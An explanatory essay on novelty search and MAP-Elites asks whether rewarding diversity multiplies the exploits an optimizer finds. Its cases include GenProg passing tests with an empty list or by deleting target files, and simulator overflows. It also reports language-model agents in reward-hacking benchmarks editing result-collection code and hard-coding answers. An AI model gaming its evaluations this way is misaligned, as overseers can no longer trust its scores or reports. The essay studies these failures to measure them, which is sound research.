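# Does Rewarding Diversity Multiply the Exploits an Optimizer Discovers?

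## How search for a best score differs from search for variety

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that designs things by trial and error. It makes many candidate designs, scores each one, and makes new candidates by altering the ones it keeps. Engineers usually want the single best design, so most of these programs select only for a high score. Since 2008 researchers have also built search algorithms that reward a candidate for behaving differently from those already found. The best known of these, the quality-diversity algorithms, return a large collection of candidates, each the best found of its kind.

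Both approaches can find exploits, meaning candidates that score well in a way the designer did not intend and would reject on seeing it. Whether rewarding variety finds more of them depends heavily on which candidates each algorithm keeps.

### The search loop

A candidate can be almost anything a computer can describe and test, such as a robot's control program, an antenna or a drug molecule. The computer stores the design as data called a genome. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares evolving such designs to horse breeding, in which a breeder mates the fastest horses and hopes for faster foals. Copying a genome stands in for reproduction, and random changes to the copy, called mutations, supply the variation. Instead of a breeder's judgement, the computer uses a fitness function to score every candidate. For a legged robot, the score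 might be the distance it walks before it falls.

*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Faldor and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version of the loop. The program starts with a population of N candidates and makes B offspring from them by mutation and often also by crossover, which combines parts of two genomes. It scores and ranks all N + B candidates, keeps the top N, deletes the rest and repeats the process. If N and B are both 100, a candidate survives a round only by ranking in the top 100 of the 200 candidates.

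The loop uses only each candidate's score. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe this as black-box search, in which the program can measure performance but has no access to the function behind the measurement. This suits walking robots and other systems that can be evaluated only in a simulator or a physical trial. With only the score to guide it, the search relies on the assumption that small changes to good candidates lead to better ones.

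### A score that points the wrong way

Search for the best score fails when the route to the best candidate runs through lower-scoring ones. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart seems like the direct way out but doesn't work; the wearer has to push them together first. Researchers call such a score deceptive. The search gets stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score although much better candidates exist elsewhere.

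Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists then at the University of Central Florida, built a maze to show the effect. It first appeared in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), and deceptive mazes remain a benchmark in recent work such as *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026). A simulated robot has 400 time steps to get from a starting point to a goal. Six rangefinders measure its distance from the walls, four more sensors indicate the direction of the goal, and a neural network turns these readings into steering and speed. What evolves is the network. Its fitness is

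f = 300 − d

where d is the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out, and the 300 simply keeps the score positive.

This would work well in an open field, but the maze has dead ends that run toward the goal and stop short of it, and a robot that drives into one earns a high score. Doing better requires a long detour. A network whose robot completes only the first part of the detour ends up farther from the goal than robots in the dead ends, so it scores worse and tends to drop out of the population before any descendant can complete the detour.

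Lehman and Stanley tested the search on a hard version of the maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. Selection by fitness solved it in 3 of 40 runs, about the same as random selection, which solved it in 4. On an easier map, selection by fitness succeeded in every run and random selection in 21 of 40. Selection by fitness usually failed on the hard map even though the underlying method, NEAT, already protected variety among the networks' structures. This did not produce enough variety in where the robots went.

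### Novelty search

Their remedy, novelty search, ignores the score and selects the candidates that behave least like those already seen. It compares candidates using a behaviour descriptor, a few measured features of what a candidate did, which the designer chooses in advance. In the maze, the descriptor is the two coordinates of the robot's final position, so two robots that end at the same point by different routes count as behaving identically.

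The novelty of a candidate x is the mean distance from its behaviour to the k nearest others:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The designer sets k, which was 15 in the first maze experiments. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) explains that the neighbours come from both the current population and an archive of past behaviours that were highly novel when they appeared. A new candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold. Without the archive, the search could return to behaviours it had already found and be rewarded for them again.

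A small example shows how the two kinds of selection can favour different robots. Suppose k = 2 and the goal is at (0, 12), just behind a wall. Three earlier robots ended in the cul-de-sac in front of that wall, at (0, 5), (0, 9) and (0, 10). Robot P ends at (0, 11). Its two nearest neighbours are 1 and 2 units away, so its novelty is 1.5. Robot Q goes in another direction and ends at (12, 0). Its two nearest neighbours are 13 and 15 units away, so its novelty is 14. P has the higher fitness, 299 against about 283, so selection for fitness favours P, while novelty search favours Q.

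The preference wears off quickly. Once Q's end point is recorded, a robot that ends at (12, 1) has a novelty of about 6.8. If that end point is recorded too, a robot that ends at (12, 2) gets 1.5, no more than P got in the cul-de-sac. To keep earning a reward, the robots have to end up somewhere new.

On the hard map, novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 evaluations on average. It used the goal's location only to detect when a run had finished.

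Novelty search is less like blind enumeration than it sounds, because a vast number of different networks lead to the same end point and the walls limit how many end points there are. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, so that robots could wander into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2.

The choice of descriptor also matters. In one variant, Lehman and Stanley used fitness itself as the descriptor, so all end points at the same distance from the goal counted as the same behaviour, even on opposite sides of the maze. Success fell to 11 runs in 40. Using a coarse descriptor did much less harm. They divided the maze into a grid and treated all end points in a square as identical. Even with a four-by-four grid, which allows only 16 behaviours, the search solved the maze, though it took about three times as many evaluations.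 The descriptor can therefore be crude, as long as it does not group together places on different routes.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search rewards a candidate for doing something new, whether it does it well or badly. Lehman and Stanley ran into this problem when they evolved the bodies and brains of simulated creatures together. They used height, mass and number of moving joints as the descriptor. Searching only for new bodies mostly produced bodies that could not move. Adding distance travelled as a second goal helped, but then the bodies naturally suited to travelling took over, much as a cheetah would outrun even a very well-made ant.

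The solution in Lehman and Stanley (2011), *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, was to let each creature compete only with creatures of similar build. Novelty search with local competition gives every candidate a novelty value, as above, and a local score, which is the number of its 15 nearest neighbours that it outperforms. Suppose a tall, light hopper travels 20 metres and beats 13 of its neighbours, while a compact runner travels 100 metres and beats 6 of its own. The hopper has the higher local score. Selection then favours candidates that no rival dominates, where dominating means doing at least as well on every measure and better on one. (The 2011 version also had a third measure, for genetic variety.)

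Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, count this as the original quality-diversity algorithm. They define the general task as dividing the space of behaviours into niches and finding the best possible candidate in each. Candidates compete only with others in the same niche, and all niches matter equally, however low their best scores.

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in 2015, serves the same purpose and is simpler. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) describes it as the most widely used quality-diversity method, and *DEI* (2026) describes it as the canonical one. It could be used, for example, to find the fastest robot of every height and weight.

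1. Choose the score, here speed, and the descriptors, here height and weight.
2. Divide the range of each descriptor into intervals. Ten bands of height and ten of weight make a grid of 100 cells, and each cell is a niche.
3. Generate some random robots, test them, and put each in the cell that matches its height and weight. Where several fall in one cell, keep the fastest.
4. Pick an occupied cell at random. Its occupant is an elite, the best robot found so far for that cell.
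5. Copy the elite's genome and mutate the copy.
6. Build the new robot in the simulator and record its speed, height and weight.
7. Find the cell that matches the new height and weight.
8. If the cell is empty, put the newcomer there. If the newcomer is faster than the occupant, replace the occupant. Otherwise discard the newcomer.
9. Return to step 4, and stop when the computing budget runs out.

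Novelty search keeps its archive as a memory separate from the population. In MAP-Elites, the grid of elites is both the archive and the population, so every new parent comes from it. Some cells may stay empty, either because no robot that fits them is physically possible or because the search never finds one.

The mutation in step 5 cannot target a cell, because nobody knows a genome's cell until the simulator has run it. An offspring often lands in a different cell from its parent. Suppose a parent runs at 3 metres per second and its offspring is shorter and runs at only 2.4. The loop that selects for the best score would probably discard the offspring. Here, the offspring takes over the cell for its own size if the best robot there runs at 2. Researchers call this goal switching. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites in a task with neural networks and found that their lineages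 had crossed large parts of the grid before reaching the elites' cells.

Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Admission to Retention* that typical versions of MAP-Elites choose parents uniformly at random, so selection for quality happens mainly when a new solution competes to replace an existing one. An elite with a low score is as likely to become a parent as the highest-scoring one in the grid.

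### What a candidate has to beat

The two kinds of algorithm are more similar than these descriptions suggest. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, put MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition in a single framework, and Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues described quality-diversity search as the ordinary evolutionary loop with one step added. Between scoring the candidates and deciding which to keep, the program converts each raw score into a competition score that also depends on the candidate's position in the space of behaviours. In MAP-Elites, the best candidate in each cell keeps its score, and every other candidate in that cell gets minus infinity.

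Five candidates score 90, 85, 80, 30 and 10, and there is room to keep three. The first three behave alike and share a cell, while the other two have a cell each. Single-objective search selects only by overall score, so it keeps 90, 85 and 80. MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate in each cell, so it keeps 90, 30 and 10. The 10 stays until something better turns up in its own cell, because it doesn't compete with the rest of the population. How a candidate earned its score makes no difference, so an exploit too weak to win overall can be kept in the same way as a legitimate design.

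Candidates can compete with their neighbours without being divided into cells. In the algorithm that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues propose, a candidate's competition score is its mean distance from the nearest candidates that outscore it, so a poor performer survives if all the better candidates are far away.

Keeping weak candidates can lower the best score a search reaches, but it can also raise it when those candidates are stepping stones to better ones. In preliminary experiments on networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, Mouret and Clune found that MAP-Elites reached a higher top score than a single-objective algorithm with the same number of evaluations, which they attributed to deception. In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) proved a related result for two families of hard selection problems.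 MAP-Elites reaches essentially the best approximation that any efficient algorithm can guarantee, in polynomial time, while a simple algorithm that uses only the score needs exponential time on some instances.

A search can also escape a dead end without an explicit reward for variety. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) split a maze robot's score by the region where the robot earned it. They then used lexicase selection, which filters the population by one sub-score after another in random order, so a robot that does well in one region can survive despite a poor total score. This method beat MAP-Elites on a deceptive maze and a chessboard puzzle without using a behaviour descriptor to guide selection. MAP-Elites generally explored better on tasks where the aim was to cover the space.

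## What counts as an exploit, and four ways exploits can multiply

A candidate is an exploit if it gets a high score in a way the designer didn't intend, and the designer would reject it on seeing it. People watching the same video of a robot can disagree about whether the designer would reject what it does. An archive can hold thousands of candidates, and the number counted as exploits depends on how these disagreements are settled.

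### Exploits and surprises

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues, collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers. It defines reward hacking, the more common name for this behaviour, as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. This definition is looser because it includes the first two conditions but not the third. People often run these searches hoping to find something they hadn't thought of, so it also counts some successes as reward hacking.

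Lehman and colleagues count a result as a surprise when it differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, and some of their surprises were good solutions. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a problem in which a program must learn which input signal to pass on, and the system returned a program that appeared to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring, so they tried every possible case, and the program got them all right. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluates them. This was unintended, but nobody had a reason to reject it.

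An exploit can also occur without a bug. One evolved lens system met the formal specification and outperformed by a factor of two the designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The software had worked correctly, and the specification didn't rule out absurd lenses.

Whether a designer would reject a solution can also depend on what the solution is for. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did this perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature and by relying on manufacturing quirks in that particular chip. Lehman and colleagues count it as a valid solution, which seems right for research into what evolved hardware can do, but a manufacturer who needed ten thousand working copies would reject it.

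### What an exploit abuses

Some exploits abuse the scoring rule. The program GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution and scores each repaired version by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

In other cases the rule is reasonable and the fault lies in the simulator or the test code. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and candidates scored well for keeping mechanical stress low. Some applied so much force that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score. In GenProg, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched a target stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the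 test code then gave perfect marks to that program and all its peers. These high-scoring candidates count as one exploit type because their marks all came from the same loophole.

Searching for variety gives an optimizer something else to exploit, the behaviour descriptor. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system in which a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) writes programming puzzles. ACES keeps the puzzles in an archive much like that of MAP-Elites. The score is a puzzle's difficulty, and the descriptor is the combination of skills needed to solve it, which another language model picks from a list of 20.

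In preliminary experiments, when asked for a puzzle that used particular skills, the generating model often wrote a simple, generic one but listed those skills in its description anyway. The labelling model labelled the puzzle to match the description, so the puzzle landed in a niche for a rare combination of skills. ACES then used such puzzles too often as examples for the next ones, and the misleading descriptions spread. Pourcel and colleagues reduced the problem by having a model describe each finished puzzle without reference to the requested skills.

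These puzzles didn't need to be difficult, because a puzzle falsely placed in an empty niche can be kept without a high score. For a descriptor exploit, "scores well" has to mean "scores well enough to keep its place".

A scoring exploit is also possible in the same system, though Pourcel and colleagues never observed one. ACES has a language model attempt each puzzle 50 times, discards the puzzle if every attempt fails, and otherwise uses the percentage of failures as the difficulty score. Suppose a puzzle's checking function ignores the answer and returns "correct" at random one time in 50. The puzzle would have about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64), which is enough to keep it, and exactly one success would give it a difficulty of 98 out of 100. That score would be false even if the puzzle's skill labels were accurate.

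When an optimizer is rewarded for novelty, the main thing it can exploit may be how its behaviour is measured. Dharna and colleagues report that a program learning to play the video game *Pokémon Red* earned a reward for each screen unlike those already stored. It stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated flowers and water kept producing new screens. After its developer raised the threshold for novelty, the program began to explore the rest of the map.

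Sorting exploits this way helps show what needs repair, but the boundaries between types are not sharp. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tasks for language-model agents, divides exploits into six categories. One is tampering with the evaluation, which abuses test code. Another is special-casing, or tailoring a solution to the visible checks, which usually takes advantage of a scoring rule that checks too little.

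Dharna and colleagues call the line between a flawed reward and a flawed environment fuzzy. In one of their examples, researchers were training agents to fight small battles in the video game *StarCraft II*. The agents ran outside the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought rather well. Dharna and colleagues classify this as an exploit of the environment because the researchers responded by changing the boundary. They add that the same behaviour would have counted as an exploit of the reward if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for the handover.

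### The robot that walked on its elbows

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used MAP-Elites in a simulator to collect a large repertoire of gaits for a six-legged robot. If the robot was later damaged, it could try promising gaits from the repertoire until it found one that let it keep walking.

The score was the distance covered in five seconds. The descriptor was six numbers, each the proportion of time that one leg touched the ground. The simulator checked for contact every 30 milliseconds, and the archive stored each proportion as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Five values for each of six legs give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, of which the search filled about 13,000.

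One cell was for gaits in which none of the robot's six feet touched the ground. The team thought it impossible to fill, but according to Lehman and colleagues, the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

The robot met this description partly because of how the team measured it. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second to make the descriptor reflect the settled gait and not the starting position, so the time the robot spent getting onto its back didn't count. Even if that time had counted, rounding to the nearest stored value, if the archive did that, might have been enough for the robot to meet the description, since 0.3 seconds on the ground is only 6% of a five-second trial.

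Lehman and colleagues list the elbow walk under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions". All four of the robot's designers co-wrote that collection, so the classification is their own. It also fits their goal of finding many different ways of walking for a robot that might break, since a gait that needs no feet could be useful to a robot with damaged feet.

The verdict is less certain if the cell meant something slightly different. Cully and colleagues described contact between each *leg* and the ground, while the main account in the 2018 collection refers to each *foot*. A caption in that collection describes the cell as walking "without using any of its legs". The elbow walk fits the description about feet but not the caption, since the elbows are joints in the legs. If the designers had needed a way to move without working legs, the same gait would have been a descriptor exploit.

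An upside-down robot could also have produced a real scoring exploit outside the simulator. The physical robot estimated its distance using a camera fixed on top, and when damage made the robot flip over, the estimate could jump several metres forward or backward. Cully and colleagues therefore set every reading below zero or above two metres to zero. Otherwise, a robot lying on its back might have recorded an excellent walk. The correction also meant that an elbow walk on the physical robot might well score zero, however well it worked.

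In 2026 Dharna and colleagues reversed the classification, although Lehman and Clune co-wrote both collections. They describe a simulated humanoid whose trials normally ended when its torso dropped too low. Researchers removed this rule to see what gaits a diversity-seeking algorithm would find. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues call this an exploit and the elbow walk a similar one. Both gaits fit their looser definition because nobody had intended them. Under the stricter definition, it is doubtful whether even the humanoid's gait is an exploit, because the researchers removed the rule to see what would happen.

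This kind of gait can also arise without pressure to fill niches. *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks* (2020) compares MAP-Elites with a standard reinforcement-learning method, which trains a single controller to earn more reward. On a simulated six-legged robot, the reinforcement-learning method quite often produced a robot that flipped over and walked upside down, which the paper describes as a local optimum made possible by the shape of the robot's legs. The median distance for that method was 1.5 metres, against 3 metres for MAP-Elites. So the elbow walk is weak evidence that diversity pressure discovers tricks other searches miss. In the 2014 experiment, the pressure certainly reserved a cell for a gait that kept the robot's feet off the ground, even if faster gaits existed elsewhere.

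### The arm that forced its gripper open

The other case also involves a body doing something its designers thought it couldn't do. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments in which Ecarlat's team used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, the arm could grasp the box and even launch it into a basket. In a follow-up experiment, the team disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close. They expected the arm to push the box clumsily.

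MAP-Elites found a movement that got around the restriction. The arm pushed the box towards its base, drew the gripper closer, and then swept the gripper quickly across the table. When the gripper hit the box, the fingers were forced apart and held the box firmly. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions, each of which counted as a new behaviour.

Lehman and colleagues put this under "Unintended Debugging", their category for evolved solutions that reveal and exploit unknown faults in software or hardware. Yet in both cases, MAP-Elites rewarded candidates for reaching parts of the descriptor space that the researchers expected to stay empty, and a strange movement surprised them. Neither surprise nor niche pressure can explain why one is valid and the other isn't.

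A better reason is that the researchers had *predicted* that no robot would walk with its feet off the ground, but had tried to *prevent* the arm from gripping. A solution that refutes a prediction can still be welcome. Forcing the fingers open, however, removed the condition that the follow-up experiment was meant to impose. If the aim was to learn what an arm can do without a grip, the result was useless, and the movement exploited the simulator's inadequate lock.

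That reason depends on the aim, however. Suppose the team had wanted a repertoire for an arm whose gripper might jam, as Cully and colleagues wanted one for a robot that might lose a leg. Knocking the fingers open against the box would then be an ingenious recovery, provided it also worked on a real arm. Lehman and colleagues don't identify a specific programming error that would settle whether the behavior is an exploit.

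Their category also contains a case that probably isn't an exploit. Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated arm that had to reach a point in midair. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved controllers slowly turned the elbow away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round, and they repeated this until the arm reached the target. This behaviour led the researchers to the fault, which is why the case counts as "debugging". But the fault made the task harder, and the controllers gained nothing from it. Counting every entry in this category as an exploit would therefore include a solution that only coped with a bug.

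### Rules for counting

Researchers who audit language-model agents have written different rules for such cases. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent carries out the action and its commands show the purpose. Editing the code that collects results would qualify. Attempts count even if the agent later reverses them or the system blocks them. The audit leaves out 11 borderline cases but lists them with the released data, so readers can classify them differently and recount.

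The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also logs attempts that earn no credit. A blocked attempt isn't an exploit under the definition used here, because it doesn't score well. A set of runs could therefore contain dozens of attempts and no exploits.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts acts, such as changing a test, whether or not the final answer is right. For agents that hard-coded answers after reading a file, it also records whether the submitted solution was correct, so readers can count by outcome instead. The two totals differ when an agent breaks a rule and still solves the problem.

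A rule that defines exploits by their purpose doesn't fit evolved candidates, because a mutation isn't an attempt to cheat and there are no commands or written reasoning from which to infer one. Their exploits have to be identified by the outcome and the designer's judgement of it. It is safer to write that judgement down before the search than after watching the videos.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, recommends that reports state the unit they count, the number of runs and the rule for deciding what is an exploit. It also raises the question of whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed, a test that would help distinguish the two robots. If the simulator counted contact by any part of a leg, the elbow walker would lose the zero-contact cell, but it would walk just as far and could compete for a different cell. If the simulator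 held the arm's fingers rigidly shut, the arm would lose its grip and presumably most of the positions that depended on it. The arm's success depends much more on the loophole, which supports the 2018 classification better than the researchers' surprise does.

It makes sense to report the total both with and without the cases that remain uncertain. Otherwise, two studies could find the same robots but reach different totals.

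### Four measures

Even with an agreed definition, "more exploits" can refer to four different quantities:

- **Exploit types per budget:** the number of distinct loopholes a search finds in a fixed number of evaluations.
- **Share of results:** the proportion of the returned candidates that are exploits.
- **Niches per exploit:** the number of niches in which candidates using the same loophole are the elites.
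- **Time to the first exploit:** the number of evaluations before any exploit appears.

The middle two are related. If an archive contains n elites and exploit type i holds mᵢ niches, then

share of exploits = (m₁ + m₂ + …) / n

The share can rise because the search finds a new loophole or because a known one spreads to more niches. A tester looking for faults would care about the new loophole, while someone who needs usable designs has reason to worry about both.

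An invented example shows how the measures can move in opposite directions. There are four niches, and honest solutions score 50 in all of them. Exploit A scores 100 but is possible only in niches 1 and 2. Exploit B scores 80 and is possible only in niche 3. Each search runs long enough to find the best candidate available to it.

Suppose single-objective search returns only exploit A, while the archive returns exploit A in niches 1 and 2, exploit B in niche 3 and a legitimate solution in niche 4. The archive contains two types of exploit instead of one, but exploits make up three quarters of its results instead of all of them.

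This happens because the descriptor is related to the loopholes. For example, A might work only for heavy robots, and the niches might be bands of weight. Now suppose the niches are paint colours instead, which don't affect whether A works. A then beats B and the honest solutions in all four niches, so the archive contains four copies of A in different colours.

| Search | Exploit types returned | Exploits among results | Niches held by A | Honest solutions returned |
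|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-objective | 1 | 1 of 1 | No archive | 0 |
| Archive, descriptor related to the loopholes | 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Archive, descriptor unrelated to the loopholes | 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 | 0 |

A user who takes only the highest-scoring candidate gets A every time. The honest solution in the archive helps only a user who also checks lower-scoring candidates and can recognise the honest one.

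Real archives can come close to the last row. Dharna and colleagues report that when ACES was started with only three puzzles, the false skill labels filled most of the niches. The archive seemed to contain a vast range of problems, but many were irrelevant code with the right words attached. Rainbow Teaming used MAP-Elites to collect prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. The classifier that scored the answers began to label safe answers unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work. Here the loophole was in the score, but this archive also contained far less than its size suggested.

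Counts of niches also depend on how finely the designer divides the space. The six-legged robot's grid had 15,625 cells. With three values per leg instead of five, it would have had 3⁶ = 729. An exploit that worked in every cell would appear about 21 times as often in the finer grid, although it would still be one loophole. The elbow walk's zero-contact cell, by contrast, was one of about 13,000 occupied cells, less than 0.01% of the archive. Counting it as an exploit would barely change exploits' share of the archive but would add one exploit type.

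The final results can understate how many types a search found. In the example, single-objective search might find B first, fill the population with it, and then discard it after finding A. The archive with the unrelated descriptor might discard B in the same way. A fair count of discoveries therefore requires a log of every candidate evaluated, because the final results show only what the user receives. With a limited budget, a search might also miss some of the exploits in the table.

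The table also doesn't show which search reaches an exploit first. Suppose only an honest parent in niche 1 can produce A, with a chance of 1 in 100 per offspring, and no parent can produce B. A single-objective population that already sits in niche 1 needs 100 offspring on average. MAP-Elites, choosing evenly among four honest elites, picks the right parent a quarter of the time, so it needs 400 on average. But if the single-objective population starts in niche 4, it first has to drift to niche 1, and selection doesn't favor moving there because honest solutions score 50 everywhere. A comparison of times therefore needs many runs from different starting points. It also has to include runs that find no exploit, with their times recorded as longer than the budget. Otherwise, a search that rarely finds exploits could look fast because only its few successes were counted.

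## Why pressure for variety could raise or lower the number of exploits

The argument that diversity pressure multiplies exploits combines several claims. Searching for variety samples behaviours more evenly than generating random genomes does, so it reaches unusual behaviours where loopholes may lie. An exploit found there only has to beat the candidates in its own niche to survive, and its offspring can carry the loophole into other niches. The optimizer can also exploit the behaviour descriptor as well as the score.

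These claims describe more than one algorithm. The theory of even sampling concerns novelty search, which ignores the score and so doesn't protect high-scoring exploits. MAP-Elites does protect exploits, but there is less reason to think it samples evenly. Both have a limited number of evaluations, and any used to seek variety can't be used to refine a single promising trick.

### Sampling behaviours instead of genomes

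Some behaviours are much easier to produce than others. In a maze, a large share of randomly chosen neural networks might drive a robot into the nearest wall, while hardly any take it to a far corner. Drawing genomes at random therefore produces the common behaviours repeatedly.

Suppose that 1 genome in 100,000 uses a certain loophole. The chance that it appears at least once among 10,000 random genomes is

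1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Now suppose that candidates using the loophole behave oddly, and their behaviours fill 1% of the behaviour space. If a search could sample that space uniformly at random, 300 samples would give it a 95% chance of finding the loophole (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

In *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* (2019), Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx claim that, in the long run, novelty search comes to act like uniform random search over behaviours, even though it cannot sample behaviours directly. It can choose only genomes and has to run each one to learn how it behaves. They present their claim as a model, which they checked against one classic experiment.

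Novelty search can take many evaluations to spread behaviors out. To solve the hard maze, a robot had to finish within five units of the goal. Even if only 1 part in 1,000 of the maze lay that close, 3,000 evenly spread end points would have had a 95% chance of including a solution. Novelty search took about 35,000 evaluations, most of which were presumably needed to get the robots to spread out.

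There is good experimental evidence that offspring do spread out under novelty search. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) compared novelty search with selection by fitness and random selection over 1,000 generations, on tasks including the hard maze and a simulated arm that pushes a ball. The researchers divided the possible final positions into 2,500 cells, generated 5,000 mutated offspring from each member of the population, and recorded where they ended up. Under novelty search, the offspring reached more cells and filled them more evenly than under the other two methods. This continued long after the population had reached the edges of the space.

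Doncieux and colleagues argue that because the reward keeps changing, selection can favour a return even to places the search visited much earlier. To test this, they restarted the population at random and froze the set of past behaviours used for comparison. Coverage fell and stayed low, but it soon recovered when the set could change as usual.

Doncieux and colleagues expect the process to fail when most mutations ruin a candidate, as in two-legged walking or mazes with narrow corridors. A fragile candidate may lose its place before it produces any working offspring. This is a problem for the argument about exploits, because a trick that depends on exact timing in a physics simulator is also likely to be fragile. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that MAP-Elites may avoid the problem, because an elite stays in its cell until a better candidate replaces it.

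But MAP-Elites may not sample as evenly. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, studied a toy problem in which all possible behaviours lie along a spiral. They measured the distance between behaviours either along the curve or straight across the gaps between its coils, and used mutations that were either unbiased or tended to push outwards. Without an archive, novelty search covered the whole spiral only when the distance followed the curve and the mutations were unbiased.

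A large enough archive made up for both faults. When the outer coils filled up, the population turned back towards the centre and then outwards again, in ever smaller swings. Archives of 50, 100 and 200 behaviours were too small to produce a full return, and reliable success required more than 1,000 behaviours. A grid archive failed to cover the spiral in 1,000 generations, even when the search drew its parents from the grid as MAP-Elites does. The search had to pick one particular cell to turn back, and it did so too rarely.

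Salehi and colleagues concede that a spiral is a special case, because there is only one path between any two points. The archive also mattered much less in the hard maze. When Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to the 250 most recent entries, novelty search still succeeded in all 40 runs and took about as long as before.

Sampling a space evenly also requires the space to have limits. In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand (2020) ran a simplified novelty search on points with five coordinates, each of which could grow without bound. The archive kept growing, but after a while the new points fell inside the region it had already covered. This happened within 500 generations at all seven population sizes tested. The populations were tiny, with at most 16 parents, and the experiment measured distances between genomes instead of behaviours. The result still suggests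 that a growing archive doesn't guarantee that the search is reaching new regions.

The baseline in the calculation at the start is random sampling, which is a poor way to optimize. If the score rises steadily on the way to a loophole, single-objective search may reach it in a few hundred evaluations, however rare the loophole is among random genomes. Sampling behaviours evenly has an advantage mainly when the score doesn't rise this way.

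The loophole must also show up in the descriptor. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues more generally that what novelty search explores depends on the practitioner's beliefs, because a person chooses which behaviours to measure. Suppose the descriptor can't distinguish candidates that use the loophole from many honest ones. Together they fill 1% of behaviour space, but only 1 in 1,000 genomes in that region uses the loophole. The chance of finding it in 300 samples spread evenly over behaviour space is then about 0.3%, compared with 95% if every genome in the region used it.

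Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, study strings of zeros and ones, with a cell for each possible number of ones. For strings of length 100, the cell for 50 ones contains about 10²⁹ strings. They point out that any one of these strings is enough to fill the cell, but finding the best one could take exponential time.

If the loophole is behaviourally distinct and the search spreads out, sampling behaviours evenly should find more types of exploit than random sampling on the same budget, and find the first one sooner. It does not directly affect how many of those exploits the search keeps.

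### Beating only the neighbours

An exploit often starts out weak. Suppose a fault in a simulator gives a robot a small push whenever its leg strikes the floor at a certain angle. The first robot to benefit travels only 3 metres, while ordinary runners cover 10. Single-objective search would probably discard that robot. MAP-Elites keeps it if the other robots of its height and weight cover less than 3 metres, and its descendants might eventually use the push to cover 50.

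Bossek and Sudholt prove that this kind of protection can make an enormous difference. In their example, changing a 0 in a string to a 1 always raises the score if nothing else changes, so the best string is all ones. But a mutation can change several bits at once, and under some of these scoring rules a string can lose more ones than it gains and still score higher. A simple evolutionary algorithm that keeps only the better of parent and offspring accepts such changes, and with a high enough mutation rate it can need exponential time to find the best string.

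MAP-Elites with a cell for each number of ones avoids the trap. A string with more ones than any before it fills an empty cell, so the algorithm keeps it whatever its score. The expected time to find the best string is O(n² log n), where n is the string length. The proof concerns only the scores, so it would also apply if the best string were an exploit.

Honest solutions also gain this protection, like the one that survived in niche 4 of the earlier example. Protection should therefore raise the number of exploit types that a search returns, but it could raise or lower their share of the results.

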